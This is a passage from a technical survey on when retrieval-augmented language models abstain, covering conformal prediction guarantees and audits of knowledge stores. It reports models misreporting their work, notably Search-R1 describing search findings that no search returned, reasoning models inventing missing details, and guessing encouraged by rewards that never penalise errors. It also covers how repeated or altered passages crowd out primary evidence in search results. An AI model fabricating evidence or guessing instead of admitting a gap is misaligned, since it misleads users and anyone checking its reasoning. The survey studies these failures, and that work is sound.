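Both comparisons with the model's memory caught most of the misleading passages but discarded many good answers. They also fail when the memory contains the same error as the passage. If someone edits the store to correct a fact that the model learned wrongly, the correction contradicts the model's memory, so the system abstains on the question that the edit should have fixed.

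The altered passages were somewhat artificial, and 13% of the 200 checked no longer made sense. Larger models may also be better at resisting them. But search programs rank passages by topic and don't check whether they are true, so an altered passage can rank as high as the original.

Repeated claims make this worse. *EchoSpec* (2026) tested search agents, which are models that decide what to search for and when to stop. When one passage merely repeated a claim, the agents reached the primary evidence in 53% to 72% of runs. With eight such passages, they reached it in 20% to 31%, because the repetitions filled the top results and the agents stopped searching too soon. They weighed the evidence well once they had it. A store that records sources could treat eight copies as one, much as a probabilistic logic program treats two facts from the same page.

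### What more searching does to abstention

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, gave nine models 1,188 questions, half of which no one can answer, such as who will win a future World Cup or how many eggs tigers lay. Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered the rate of correct abstention on the unanswerable ones from about 54% to 48%.

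One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for most of that fall, because its abstention rate dropped from 61% to 28%. The average for the other eight fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%, and Kimi-K2's rate rose slightly. Those eight models' accuracy on answerable questions rose by almost 13 percentage points, so search was probably worth having for them unless errors were very harmful. Repeated searching was harder to justify, because when Xie and colleagues allowed o4-mini more searches, its accuracy levelled off after about seven while its abstention kept getting worse.

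Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (October 2026) found in *DeclineCraft* that one search usually improves abstention. They tested 27 models on the video game Minecraft, using wiki pages from before April 2025 as the store and asking about items that the wiki documented only later. They ran each model with step-by-step reasoning on, off or both ways, giving 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting. A single search raised correct abstention in 38 of them. Letting the models request up to two more searches lowered it in 30.

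The two results are consistent. A model can recognise a question about a future World Cup from its wording, so search only adds distracting pages. The wording of a question about copper horse armour doesn't show that the item is too new for the store. The model infers this from retrieved passages that list leather, iron, gold and diamond armour but not copper. In both experiments, further searching made abstention less common, perhaps because more related text makes it seem that an answer is close to being found.

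DeclineCraft also distinguishes admitting a gap from denying that the thing exists. When asked how much protection copper horse armour gives, Gemma 4 31B replied that its passages didn't contain the answer. Qwen3 32B, with reasoning on, replied that the item was not recognised in the game and "would provide 0 armor points". The correct figure is 4. Qwen made the closed-world assumption, treating the item's absence from an out-of-date wiki as proof that it didn't exist. A program that counts any refusal as an abstention would miss this mistake, and the user would come away believing that there is no such armour.

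### Why training to reason can reduce abstention

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 sources. One example is how much of a drug to give a dog when the prescription is 5 mg per kilogram and the dog's weight is missing. The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained.

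Training for step-by-step reasoning lowered abstention by 24% on average in two models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, compared with the ordinary models they were built from. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects this training is meant to improve. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy but generally didn't improve its abstention, and sometimes worsened it. The reasoning text often included expressions of doubt, but the models then gave a definite answer anyway, sometimes after inventing the missing detail.

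*EchoSpec* gives a likely reason. Developers often train such models by rewarding answers that match a reference and giving no reward for wrong answers or abstentions. Since errors carry no penalty, the threshold rule favors any guess with a chance of being right over abstaining. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B to search under this reward, using only answerable questions. Within 100 training steps, the model's abstention rate on questions whose evidence they had deleted fell from 47% to between 3% and 14%.

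The models in *AbstentionBench* are old, but Thakur and colleagues found a similar effect in newer ones. Without search, turning on reasoning made 8 of 13 models abstain correctly less often, and none more often. Most of the models' correct abstentions that disappeared were replaced by denials like Qwen's, so the result depends on counting those denials as errors. With search, the effect varied between models.

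### Models of late 2026

The most informative test of recent models is in *Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026). The researchers deleted every Wikipedia passage that contained the answer to any of 557 questions, then let the models search what remained. In the first version of the test, the search tool returned its closest passages as usual. In the second, it returned a notice that no reliable results were found. In the third, the tool worked as usual, but the researchers instructed the model to answer "unknown" if it found no supporting evidence. The table shows how often each model abstained, averaged over the two sets of questions.

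| Model | Ordinary search | Search reports a miss | Told to abstain without evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 94% | 19% |
| Qwen3-32B | 31% | 100% | 42% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 57% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 3% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 4% | 21% |

The two newest models abstained least. With ordinary search, Opus 5.5 answered about 41% of the questions correctly from memory and about 51% wrongly, though the automatic scoring probably counted some right answers as wrong. Even if every answer had been right, the fourth claim would fail, because none of the answers could have come from the store. In the first two versions, the models had no instruction to abstain without evidence, so answering from memory was defensible. In the third version they had one, but Sonnet 5.5 still answered about 64% of the questions and Opus 5.5 about 73%.

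A sixth model, Search-R1, was trained with the kind of reward that *EchoSpec* criticises. Even after the tool reported a miss, it abstained in under 1% of cases. In 72% of its wrong answers in those cases, its reasoning described a finding that no search had returned, which would mislead someone checking the reasoning.

Reporting a miss works very well for the models that do respond to it, but in this test the researchers told the tool when to report one. A realistic detector, set to interrupt at most 5% of answerable questions, detected only 16% of the misses on one set and 37% on the other. A language model acting as judge detected 61% and 71%, but also refused about a third of the answerable questions.

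Recent models abstain much more when "not enough evidence" is one of the available answers. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) offered Opus 5.5 this option on data-analysis tasks. The model never chose it when the original data were available, but chose it in 59% of runs after the researchers withdrew the data. *EarthRecord* (2026), which uses satellite images instead of text, scored "insufficient evidence" as the right answer to 12 questions. Opus 5.5 gave that answer in 35 of 36 runs, and GPT-6 Astra gave it in all 36.

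However, Astra also abstained in 39% of runs on questions there that asked the models to recognise something in the images, compared with 4% for Opus 5.5. Astra declined 25 of these questions in every run, and Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those 25 correctly in every run. Those 12 questions were answerable, so only Astra's own limits justified its abstaining on them.

A high abstention rate can also have little to do with whether the answer is missing. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions with and without the correct option. With the correct option present, abstention ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra. Removing the correct option raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. Most of the variation in abstention came from how cautious each model was in general.

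Wording also affects how often models abstain. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), a user's insistence on a claim raised abstention by 41 percentage points in one model when the evidence was neutral. In another model, a confident earlier reply lowered abstention by 32 points. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), an added instruction made open models abstain more, but not in line with the confidence threshold they were given.

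So current models can abstain, but the fifth claim doesn't yet hold by default for text stores. The store's owner has to explicitly give the model the option to abstain, in a form that model responds to, and use questions from the same store to measure how often it abstains when it should answer.

### Whether a model can say why it is unsure

*Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) tested 18 models on more than 3,500 questions without search. A model could answer, reply "data uncertain" if the question was ambiguous or incomplete, or reply "model uncertain" if the question had an answer that the model couldn't find. A system should ask the user for clarification after a "data uncertain" reply and look something up after a "model uncertain" reply.

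The researchers scored each label with F1, counting "model uncertain" as correct only for answerable questions that the model had failed to answer correctly. Most models were better at recognising faulty questions than at recognising their own limits. On factual questions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72 for recognising faulty questions and 29 for recognising its own limits. GPT-4o had the best average, 72.

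Reasoning had mixed effects. In mathematics, the version of Qwen3-235B without extended reasoning scored 85 for recognising its own limits, while the reasoning version scored 0, although the two solved about the same number of problems. Ren and colleagues suggest that training to reason biases a model strongly towards treating problems as solvable, so when it fails, it attributes the failure to the question. But GPT-5 mini, also a reasoning model, scored 90, and reasoning improved Qwen3-32B's score on factual questions.

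Neither label covers information missing from the store, because the models had no documents to consult. A system that searches text needs another reply for that case, such as "no retrieved passage gives the director's birth year". A program can't check this reply as easily as a failed lookup, because someone has to read the passages.

### Text compared with a knowledge graph

Text covers more than any graph built from it, which is one reason models with retrieved passages beat limited memory models at completing Wikipedia sentences. But a collection of passages, unlike a graph, has no empty fields to show which facts are missing. For example, a graph can have an entry for Bong Joon-ho with no date of birth, and a program can find all the other directors whose date of birth is missing.

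Documents also rarely mention that something is unknown. Xie and colleagues sorted the pages that models retrieved for unanswerable questions, and only 13% to 22% gave any sign that the question had no answer. When a model retrieved only pages with such a sign, it abstained correctly 89% to 99% of the time, compared with 16% to 20% when every page seemed to support an answer. But adding ten artificial pages of this kind per question raised abstention only from 50% to 54%, perhaps because the search ranked them too low.

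A system can use both kinds of store if it records failed lookups. It would query the graph first, search the text only if the graph has no answer, and then show the user both results: "The graph has no date of birth for this person. One web page gives 1969."

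## Statistical guarantees on error and what they assume

Researchers measured the abstention rates in the last two sections after running the systems. The owner of a knowledge store may want a guarantee in advance, for example that the system will miss the right answer to at most one question in five. Conformal prediction provides such guarantees by using held-out examples to choose a threshold that bounds this error rate.

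### Nine calibration questions

The most common version, split conformal prediction, needs questions with known answers that were not used to train the system. Suppose the owner of a knowledge graph has nine such questions and allows an error rate of 0.2. The system gives every candidate answer a score, and a lower score means a better fit with the question.

1. For each of the nine questions, the owner notes the score of the right answer. In order, the scores are 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.15, 0.21, 0.26, 0.34, 0.47 and 0.81.
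2. The owner multiplies 9 + 1 by 1 − 0.2, which gives 8 (a fraction would be rounded up), and takes the eighth smallest score, 0.47, as the threshold.
3. For a new question, the system returns every candidate that scores 0.47 or less. Asked which country Christopher Manning's university is in, it might score the USA at 0.10, the UK at 0.39 and Australia at 0.52. It then returns the USA and the UK.

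This can be proved by ranking the score of the new question's right answer among the other nine scores. If the new question comes from the same source as the other nine, that score is equally likely to take any of the ten places. It is at or below the threshold if it takes one of the first eight, which has probability 0.8. Ties can only raise this probability. The proof does not require the scores to be probabilities, or even to be good at separating right answers from wrong ones.

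Guaranteeing a lower error rate takes more calibration questions. For an error rate of 0.05, the formula requires the tenth smallest of nine scores, which doesn't exist, so the system would have to return every candidate. The owner needs at least 19 calibration questions before the system can rule out any candidates with a 95% guarantee.

### Why the size of the set matters

A system with useless scores can still meet its error guarantee by returning nearly every possible answer, so readers can judge how informative a result is by the size of the set. Returning only the USA rules out every other country at the chosen error rate, which narrows the answer far more than returning forty countries. Coverage is the share of questions whose set contains a right answer, not the share that the system answers. *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings* (2025) reports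 that sets grew as the required coverage rose, and that better models reached the same coverage with smaller sets.

Some answer sets are large because the question has several right answers. In *Towards Trustworthy Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked their system which religions people practise in Indonesia. With an allowed error of 0.2, it returned all four listed answers, along with a book about religion on Java and another name for Sanskrit. An earlier system had returned only Islam, which would also have counted as a success because the guarantee is only that the set contains at least one right answer.

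### Two methods for knowledge graphs

In October 2024, Ni and colleagues applied conformal prediction to multi-step questions over knowledge graphs. Their system uses a threshold when it chooses which links to follow, when it decides which of the entities it reaches to keep as candidates, and when it compares those candidates with an answer that a language model wrote from the paths.

Each of these steps can lose the right answer, so the allowed error has to be divided among them. If the total allowed is 0.1, giving each step a third is safe, because the total error can't exceed the sum of the three. If the steps tend to fail on the same questions, though, this makes the sets larger than necessary. Ni and colleagues instead tried many combinations of the three error rates on the calibration questions and looked for one that produced small sets while keeping the total error within the limit.

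On WebQSP, their sets covered 92.3% of questions at an allowed error of 0.1, with an average of 68.6 entities per set. At 0.2, they covered 83.1% with 17.9 entities. For the longer questions in CWQ, they covered 81.4% with 140 entities.

The results met their targets, but the statistical guarantee is weaker than it looks. Ni and colleagues wanted 95% confidence that the chosen combination was within budget. A single test can pass a bad combination 5% of the time, so if twenty bad combinations were tested, one would pass on average. The usual correction makes every test stricter, but Ni and colleagues found it too conservative and used a rule of thumb instead. They also calibrated on questions they had already used to train part of the system, and a system usually does better on those than on new ones.

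Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Path Reasoning*, found a further problem with setting thresholds step by step. For example, if the question is where the director of *Inception* studied and the first step drops Christopher Nolan, the second step can't reach his university. The first step's threshold is calculated from all the calibration questions, so each question's scores at the second step depend on all the others. The scores are then no longer interchangeable, and the argument about ten equally likely places fails. A final check of the total error on fresh questions could have restored the guarantee, but Ni and colleagues reused the calibration questions.

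Conformal Path Reasoning, from May 2026, gives each complete path a score, where lower is better. Each calibration question then contributes one number, the lowest score among the paths that end at a right answer. The steps within a question still depend on one another, but that dependence is contained within the one number, so the proof applies again. The researchers also trained a small network to tell right paths from those with one wrong step, which makes the sets smaller.

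The table shows the coverage and average number of entities per set that the newer paper reports for both methods. PathQuestion and PathQuestion-Large are two more datasets of multi-step questions.

| Questions | Allowed error | Ni and colleagues | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | 0.3 | 72.3%, 98.8 entities | 76.8%, 17.8 entities |
| WebQSP | 0.5 | 51.8%, 14.3 entities | 61.4%, 7.1 entities |
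| CWQ | 0.3 | Missed the target | 76.6%, 24.0 entities |
| CWQ | 0.6 | 42.1%, 120.2 entities | 50.2%, 8.4 entities |
| PathQuestion | 0.3 | Missed the target | 70.1%, 21.8 entities |
| PathQuestion-Large | 0.3 | Missed the target | 71.3%, 20.9 entities |

The newer method does better throughout the table, but how much better is uncertain. In their own paper, Ni and colleagues report 83.1% coverage on WebQSP with 17.9 entities, which beats the newer method's 76.8% with a set of the same size. The newer paper has no results for targets above 70%, so it doesn't show how large the sets would be for a user who wants 90% coverage. About twenty entities for 70% is already a lot to read.

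Coverage was also higher than it should have been. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard upper limit, which is that without ties, average coverage exceeds the target by at most 1/(n + 1) for n calibration questions. Lin and colleagues used 283 calibration questions on WebQSP, which makes the limit 0.4 percentage points, but at a target of 20% their sets covered 50.8%. Chance can't explain a gap of 30 points, so either many scores were tied or the calibration questions were harder than the test questions. The error was on the safe side here, but calibration questions easier than the test questions would have pushed coverage below the target.

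### Removing claims from a text

A biography or an explanation has no short list of candidates, so methods for text use the threshold as a filter. In the basic version, which Mohri and Hashimoto published in 2024, a program splits an answer into single claims and gives each a confidence score. For every calibration answer, the owner finds the lowest cut-off that removes all the false claims. The conformal threshold is calculated from these cut-offs, and the system deletes every claim in a new answer that scores below it. The guarantee is that every remaining claim is true in at least, say, 90% of answers.

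If the filter deletes every claim in an answer, the answer counts as a success because it contains no false claims. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) had two small models answer questions from three sets after up to three rounds of searching. Without a filter, 56% to 76% of answers were fully supported. With a 95% target, the share rose to 96% to 97%, but the filter deleted 69% to 96% of all claims.

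The worst case was GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. At the 95% target, only 9.7% of its answers kept any claim, and only 71.7% of those were fully supported, barely more than the 70.3% at the 80% target. At a penalty of 3, a user who trusted the 95% target and relied on the surviving answers would lose about 0.13 points per answer. On TriviaQA, nearly half of the same model's answers kept a claim at the 95% target, and 95% of those were fully supported.

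The filter scored a claim by its similarity to a retrieved document and that document's similarity to the question, so a false claim that uses the right vocabulary can score high. The experiment also used only 30 calibration questions at a time, so a 95% target sets the threshold at the highest of the 30 cut-offs. One high-scoring false claim can then raise the threshold so far that the filter removes every claim from most answers. More calibration questions would fix that, but they wouldn't make the score better at separating true claims from false ones.

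*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of scoring claims. Small models that check whether a document supports a claim did at least as well as language models asked for their confidence, with less than a hundredth of the computation. At high factuality targets, however, filtering with any of the scores tested removed most of the true claims.

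### Claims that rest on other claims

Deleting single claims can also ruin an argument. In an example from Rubin-Toles and colleagues, a model has to find p and q from points on a straight line. It derives two expressions for the slope, −3/2 and −9/(p − 2), sets them equal and gets p = 8. Later it makes an arithmetic error and gets q = −16.5 instead of −21.5. The basic filter removes the error, but it also removes the second expression for the slope. The answer still includes the next step, which sets the two expressions equal, but no longer includes the second expression that this step depends on.

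Rubin-Toles and colleagues require "coherent factuality", which means that each claim must follow from the question, accepted facts and the claims before it. GPT-4o draws a graph showing which claims depend on which others. The filter keeps a claim only if all the claims it depends on are also kept, and the method calibrates on these connected groups. On competition mathematics, it reached 90% factuality while keeping close to 80% of the claims.

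The model also made fewer errors when it tried again from its filtered answers. Before filtering, 28% of its answers were wrong. When it completed its own filtered work at an allowed error of 0.05, the rate fell to 10% with the coherent filter and 26% with the basic one.

GPT-4o struggled to draw the graphs for long solutions. For biographies, the graphs made no sense because facts about a person mostly don't follow from one another. When an engine computes an answer from a store, no guessed graph is needed, because the answer's lineage already records which facts each conclusion depends on.

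### Saying something less specific

When a system abstains, it leaves out what it does know. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, by Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, makes the answer vaguer instead. If a model is unsure whether the largest US city is Los Angeles or New York, it can still answer "a coastal city".

The system asks a small Llama model the same question 100 times and groups the replies by meaning. It starts with the most common answer and adds similar ones until the set covers a large enough share of the 100 replies, with the threshold determined by calibration. GPT-4o then writes a claim that fits every answer in the set and, ideally, no others. When asked where the performer Pepi Litman was born, the model first answered Kyiv. That was wrong, as was the next version, a major cultural centre "in central or eastern Ukraine". The version with only "of Ukraine" was right.

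On SimpleQA, the vaguer answers were right more often than GPT-4o's precise ones, and the method beat abstention by a wide margin. But the scoring accepted any relevant claim consistent with the right answer, so "a coastal city" scored as well as "New York". By a separate measure, the answers became steadily less informative as they became more reliable. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the user. "Ukraine" is all that someone sorting performers by country needs, but it is little help to someone planning a visit to Litman's birthplace.

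A store could do this without asking a model 100 times. If it holds several candidate birthplaces, each with a "located in" link to Ukraine, the system can add up their probabilities and answer "Ukraine".

### Guarantees for abstention

None of these methods yet provides the bound needed for the fifth claim, on errors among the questions the system chooses to answer. Answering only when the answer set has a single member doesn't provide it either. Suppose that of 100 questions, 50 get a single candidate and 50 get many, and that coverage is 80%, so 80 of the sets contain the right answer. All 50 of the large sets could contain it while only 30 of the single candidates are right. Users would see only the single candidates, so they would get 60% accuracy despite the 80% coverage guarantee.

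Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, address this directly. Their system computes an uncertainty score for each answer and abstains above a threshold. The owner chooses how often the system should answer, and calibration sets the threshold accordingly. A lower bound on accuracy among the answered questions then follows from Bayes' rule:

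accuracy ≥ (share of right answers kept × share of all answers that are right) / (share of questions answered).

For example, suppose the model is right on half of the calibration questions, the threshold lets it answer half of all questions, and 80% of its right answers pass. The bound is 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.5, or 0.8, apart from a small correction for the number of calibration questions. At a penalty of 3, this system should answer, because 0.8 is above 0.75.

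The bound is less firm than the one for answer sets because the proof treats the share of right answers in the calibration set as the true rate. If a model gets 50 of 100 calibration questions right, its true rate could easily be 42% or 58%, and the bound would change by the same proportion. An owner who needs a strict guarantee has to account for this sampling error separately.

Much again depends on the score. Xu and colleagues based their score on the model's internal state, measuring how strongly the layers thought to hold factual knowledge change the answer as it is produced. On Natural Questions, the score ranked a right answer from a small Gemma model above a wrong one 83% of the time, compared with 68% for the model's ordinary word probabilities. Across six sets of questions, answers that passed the threshold were right 75% of the time on average, the highest among the methods compared.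 A system with that accuracy breaks even when the penalty for a wrong answer is 3.

### An average, not a promise about one question

A conformal guarantee averages over all the questions a system might receive. Suppose four-fifths of the questions are about birthplaces and the rest are about employers. If the sets cover 95% of the birthplace questions and only 20% of the employer questions, overall coverage is still 80%. Someone who asks only about employers gets a set that lacks the correct answer four times out of five. As with stored probabilities, the remedy is to calibrate each relation separately where there are enough known answers.

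The guarantee also averages over the choice of calibration questions, so a particular set can give coverage below the guaranteed level. With nine questions and no ties, there is about a 20% chance that the threshold covers fewer than 70% of later questions, and a 7% chance that it covers fewer than 60%. With 999 questions, coverage would almost always be between 77% and 83%.

### When new questions differ from the old ones

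The proof also assumes that new questions come from the same source as the calibration questions. Chen and colleagues deliberately broke this assumption. When they calibrated the claim filter on GPT-4 text and applied it to text from a small Qwen model, factuality could fall below the target, especially on mathematics. When they replaced some true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones, factuality dropped sharply. Adding enough false claims to the calibration answers restored factuality to the target but left many more answers empty. The owner would also have to know in advance how many false claims to expect, because adding too few to the calibration set left factuality well below the target.

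This assumption conflicts with one of the main reasons for having a knowledge store, which is that people can edit it. Each batch of new triples adds candidate answers and paths, which changes the scores, so a threshold set in January has no guarantee for the store in June. The owner has to keep a set of questions with known answers, update the answers when the facts change, and recalibrate after large edits.

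### When the answer is not in the graph

If only 70% of questions have their answer in the graph, even a set containing every entity in the graph cannot reach 90% coverage. Xu and colleagues point out the same limit for methods that choose among answers sampled from a language model. The target must stay below the share of calibration questions for which the right answer appears in the samples.

The subgraphs in the KG-Guard experiments lacked the answer so often that no method of choosing entities from them could guarantee 70% coverage on WebQSP or CWQ.

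In Conformal Path Reasoning, a question gets an infinite score if none of the retrieved paths ends at a right answer. If 30% of the calibration scores are infinite and the allowed error is 0.1, the threshold is also infinite, and the system returns every path it retrieved. The published proof assumes that an infinite score is always above the threshold, which is false when the threshold is infinite, so the theorem holds only for finite thresholds.

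An infinite threshold at least shows clearly that the target is out of reach. The owner may be tempted to leave unanswerable questions out of the calibration set because they have no right answer to score. The threshold then looks normal, but the system misses its target once users ask about things the graph lacks.

One remedy would be to add "not in the graph" as a candidate answer, which is the correct answer for the missing 30%. The owner could score and calibrate it like any other candidate. A reader who gets the set "USA, or not in the graph" can see the best guess and that the graph may lack the answer.

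### A threshold is not a probability

The 0.47 in the first example is a threshold that bounds how often a system errs over many questions. It doesn't mean that any given answer has a 47% chance of being right, or that an answer scoring 0.10 is more than four times as good as one scoring 0.47. The 0.6 stored beside the penicillin triple is instead a degree of belief in one fact about one patient.

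A doctor deciding whether to prescribe penicillin needs a probability of the kind held in the store. At an allowed error of 0.2, a conformal system might return the set "allergic, not allergic". This correctly shows that the system can't rule out either answer, but the doctor can't tell from it whether the chance of an allergy is 60% or 6%, and needs that figure to apply the threshold rule.

The conformal guarantee holds even when the scores are bad. If the stored probabilities are too high, a conformal system that uses 1 − p as its score still meets its target on average, because the errors show up on the calibration questions and the sets grow. Combining steps also requires no independence assumption, unlike multiplying stored probabilities. If two sets each miss the right answer at most 10% of the time, both contain it at least 80% of the time, however the errors are related.

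## What a person can check in the store and what it cannot express

The sixth claim is that a person can check all this, which in practice takes three audits. A doctor audits a single answer by looking at the facts behind it. The store's owner audits its correctness by finding out what share of its entries are wrong, and its completeness by estimating how many facts it lacks. A store can pass one audit and fail the others. For example, every entry could be true while half of the patients' allergies are missing.

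### An audit report for one answer

*An Interaction Language Model* (Ganguly, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes an audit report for every question. Its store covers molecular diffusion, the spreading of particles through a material. It holds 782 phenomena and 635 directed links between them, such as "temperature gradient leads to diffusion". Claude 3.7 Sonnet extracted these from research papers, paragraph by paragraph. A user names a cause and an effect, and the system looks for a chain of links that connects them.

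When asked how a temperature gradient leads to mass transfer, the system returned a chain with diffusion in the middle. These are the main figures for its two links.

| | Temperature gradient → diffusion | Diffusion → mass transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting paragraphs | 12 | 5 |
| Evidence weight | 23.6 | 10.3 |
| Score p | 0.432 | 0.116 |
| Rank among links from the same phenomenon | 1 of 15 | 1 of 40 |

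An audit report also quotes up to three supporting paragraphs for each link and lists the main alternatives. A link's weight is the number of papers that support it plus the sum of Claude's confidences for each paragraph, which lie between 0 and 1. The score p is the link's weight divided by the total weight of all links that leave the same phenomenon.

An outsider can read the quoted paragraphs, judge whether they support the link, and redo the arithmetic. For the link from diffusion to mass transfer, the reported weight is too high. Five paragraphs can come from at most five papers, and their confidences can add up to at most 5, so the weight should be no more than 10. Perhaps five is the number of papers, and there are more paragraphs. The error is minor, but a reader could not have found it if the answer had given no figures.

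The threshold rule can't use the score p as a probability. Ganguly and colleagues warn that p is only a normalised evidence score. If a phenomenon has a single outgoing link, that link scores 1 even when it rests on one paragraph, and they report that half of the phenomena have only one. The link from temperature gradient to diffusion has much more evidence but scores 0.432, because 14 other links share the total. If someone added another link from temperature gradient with a weight of 10, the score would fall to about 0.37, although the evidence for diffusion would not have changed.

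An outsider can't check at least nine of the twelve paragraphs, because the report leaves them out. Nobody has measured how often links with a given confidence are right. A paper that found no effect can't lower a link's weight, because the formula only adds support. The twelve paragraphs also cover materials as different as coal and porous liquids, so each link could be right for some material while no single material shows the whole chain.

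Failed searches are even harder to audit. When the system finds no chain, it returns "goal not reached", which a reader could easily take to mean that the literature doesn't support the connection. In eight test questions, the graph linked the cause directly to the effect, but the system failed on all eight because the cause was absent from the training data of the model that proposes chains. The system also handled only 1 of 14 alternative names (such as "apparent viscosity" for "viscosity") correctly. Only 145 of the 983 papers in the collection contributed a link, partly because the researchers left some papers unprocessed to save money. The system returns the same message whether a connection is missing from the literature, from the processed papers or only from the search.

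The refusals are still useful. The system refused 26 of the 31 questions that the graph was not supposed to support, while Claude Opus 4.7, working without the graph, produced a chain for all 31. Across the whole test, only 4 of the 568 steps in Claude's chains matched a link in the graph. This is weak evidence against the other 564 steps, because Claude chose its own names for the phenomena.

### How many entries to check

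One audit report says nothing about the rest of the store. To learn how often the store is wrong, the owner can pick entries at random and have someone check them. If a share e of all entries are wrong and the owner checks n of them, then in about 95% of samples the measured share will be within

1.96 × √(e(1 − e)/n)

of the true one. Suppose e is about 5% and the owner wants to know it to within one percentage point. Setting the expression to 0.01 and solving for n gives

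n = 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01² ≈ 1,825.

The formula doesn't include the size of the store, so 1,825 checks are enough for a million triples or a billion. A very small store needs fewer, about 470 for one with 635 entries. At two minutes each, 1,825 checks take about 61 hours. Halving the margin of error quadruples the number of checks. By the same formula, the sample of 1,000 triples from the GPTKB store, of which 75.5% were true, has a margin of error of about 2.7 points.

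Reviewers can rule out a high error rate with fewer checks than they would need to measure the rate. If they check 300 random entries and find no errors, the owner can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the entries are wrong.

A single error rate for a whole store can mislead because people don't use all entries equally. Suppose a tenth of the entries answer 90% of the questions, and 14% of these popular entries are wrong, compared with 4% of the others. The error rate of the store is 5%, but 13% of the answers are wrong. The owner should therefore also check a sample drawn in proportion to use. Estimating a separate error rate for each relation takes more checks. KARLA's graph has 99 relations, and if each had an error rate of about 5%, measuring each rate to within one percentage point would take about 180,000 checks in total.

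Reviewers make mistakes too. If they overlook 20% of the wrong entries and reject 3% of the correct ones, a store with 5% errors will appear to have about 6.9%. That difference is larger than the one-point margin, and checking more entries won't reduce it. To correct the figure, the owner has to ask experts to recheck some of the entries and use the results to estimate how often reviewers make each kind of mistake.

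In a probabilistic store, the owner also has to check calibration, with a separate sample for each level of probability. Facts stored near 0.5 need the largest samples, because e(1 − e) is largest there. Measuring the accuracy of facts stored at 0.6 to within one percentage point would take about 9,200 checks. Measuring it to within three points would take about 1,000, which is more realistic.

### Estimating what is missing

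No sample of the entries can show how many facts the store lacks. An owner can estimate that number with capture–recapture, a method biologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then see how many fish in a later catch have marks. For a store, two extraction programs take the place of the two catches.

Suppose program A finds 600 facts about a topic and program B finds 500, with 300 in common. A found 300 of B's 500 facts, or 60%. If A also found 60% of all facts about the topic, the total is 600/0.6 = 1,000. Together the programs found 600 + 500 − 300 = 800 facts, so about 200 are missing from both. By the standard formula for random error, the total is within about 50 of 1,000.

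That small margin is misleading because it assumes that A is equally likely to find a fact whether or not B has found it. Two programs that read the same web pages both find the facts that thousands of pages repeat, and both miss the ones that appear on a single obscure page. The counts in this example are also consistent with a very different total.

| | Facts that exist | Found by A | Found by B | Found by both |
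|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known facts | 500 | 400 | 350 | 280 |
| Obscure facts | 1,500 | 200 | 150 | 20 |
| All facts | 2,000 | 600 | 500 | 300 |

The programs report the same 600, 500 and 300 as before, but 1,200 facts are missing instead of 200. The overlap is large mostly because both programs read the popular pages, so it doesn't suggest, as a large overlap normally would, that little remains to be found.

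If the owner can separate well-known facts from obscure ones, estimating each group separately fixes the problem. The estimate is 400 × 350/280 = 500 for the well-known facts and 200 × 150/20 = 1,500 for the obscure ones. The second estimate rests on only 20 matches. With 25 matches it would be 1,200, and with 15 it would be 2,000. These calculations miss facts that appear on no web page. To count those, the owner needs a different kind of source, such as pharmacy records or interviews with patients.

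Errors by the programs raise the estimate instead. If 100 of A's facts and a different 100 of B's are false, removing them leaves 500 and 400 facts with 300 in common, and the estimated total drops from 1,000 to 667. The estimate is also too high if the programs give the same person different names, because some shared facts then look like separate ones. An owner should therefore check and match the facts before counting them. After that, the estimate of what is missing is likely to be too low, so it is best read as a minimum.

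Even a rough estimate of the store's completeness helps to interpret a missing entry. Suppose 10% of patients are allergic to penicillin, and the store records 80% of the real allergies and no false ones. By Bayes' rule, a patient with no entry is allergic with probability 0.02/0.92, or about 2.2%, so the system can answer "not allergic" as long as the penalty for a wrong answer is below 45. If the store records only 40% of allergies, as 800 facts out of 2,000 would imply, the probability rises to 6.25% and the limit falls to 15. The calculation assumes that every real allergy is equally likely to be missing, so it would underestimate the risk for a patient whom nobody had asked about allergies.

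### What triples leave out

These audits cover only facts that the store can record. Suppose a patient's file says that the patient had a mild rash at age six after a penicillin injection, and that a virus may have caused it. A program that reads the file might store (patient, allergic to, penicillin) with a probability of 0.6. This entry leaves out the severity, the age, the injection and the virus. The store has no fields for these details, so no empty field shows that the file contained them.

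None of the three audits would reveal the loss. A doctor who looked up the triple would find its source, a reviewer might well accept it as correct, and two programs that write triples would omit the same details.

Ganguly and colleagues' graph leaves out similar details. One of its chains runs from higher pressure through compression and porosity to diffusion, but the links don't record whether compression raises or lowers the porosity, by how much, or in which materials. Another chain runs from a pressure increase through diffusion to mass transfer. Claude Opus 4.7 commented that pressure usually affects diffusion only indirectly, by creating other gradients, but the graph has no way to record that comment.

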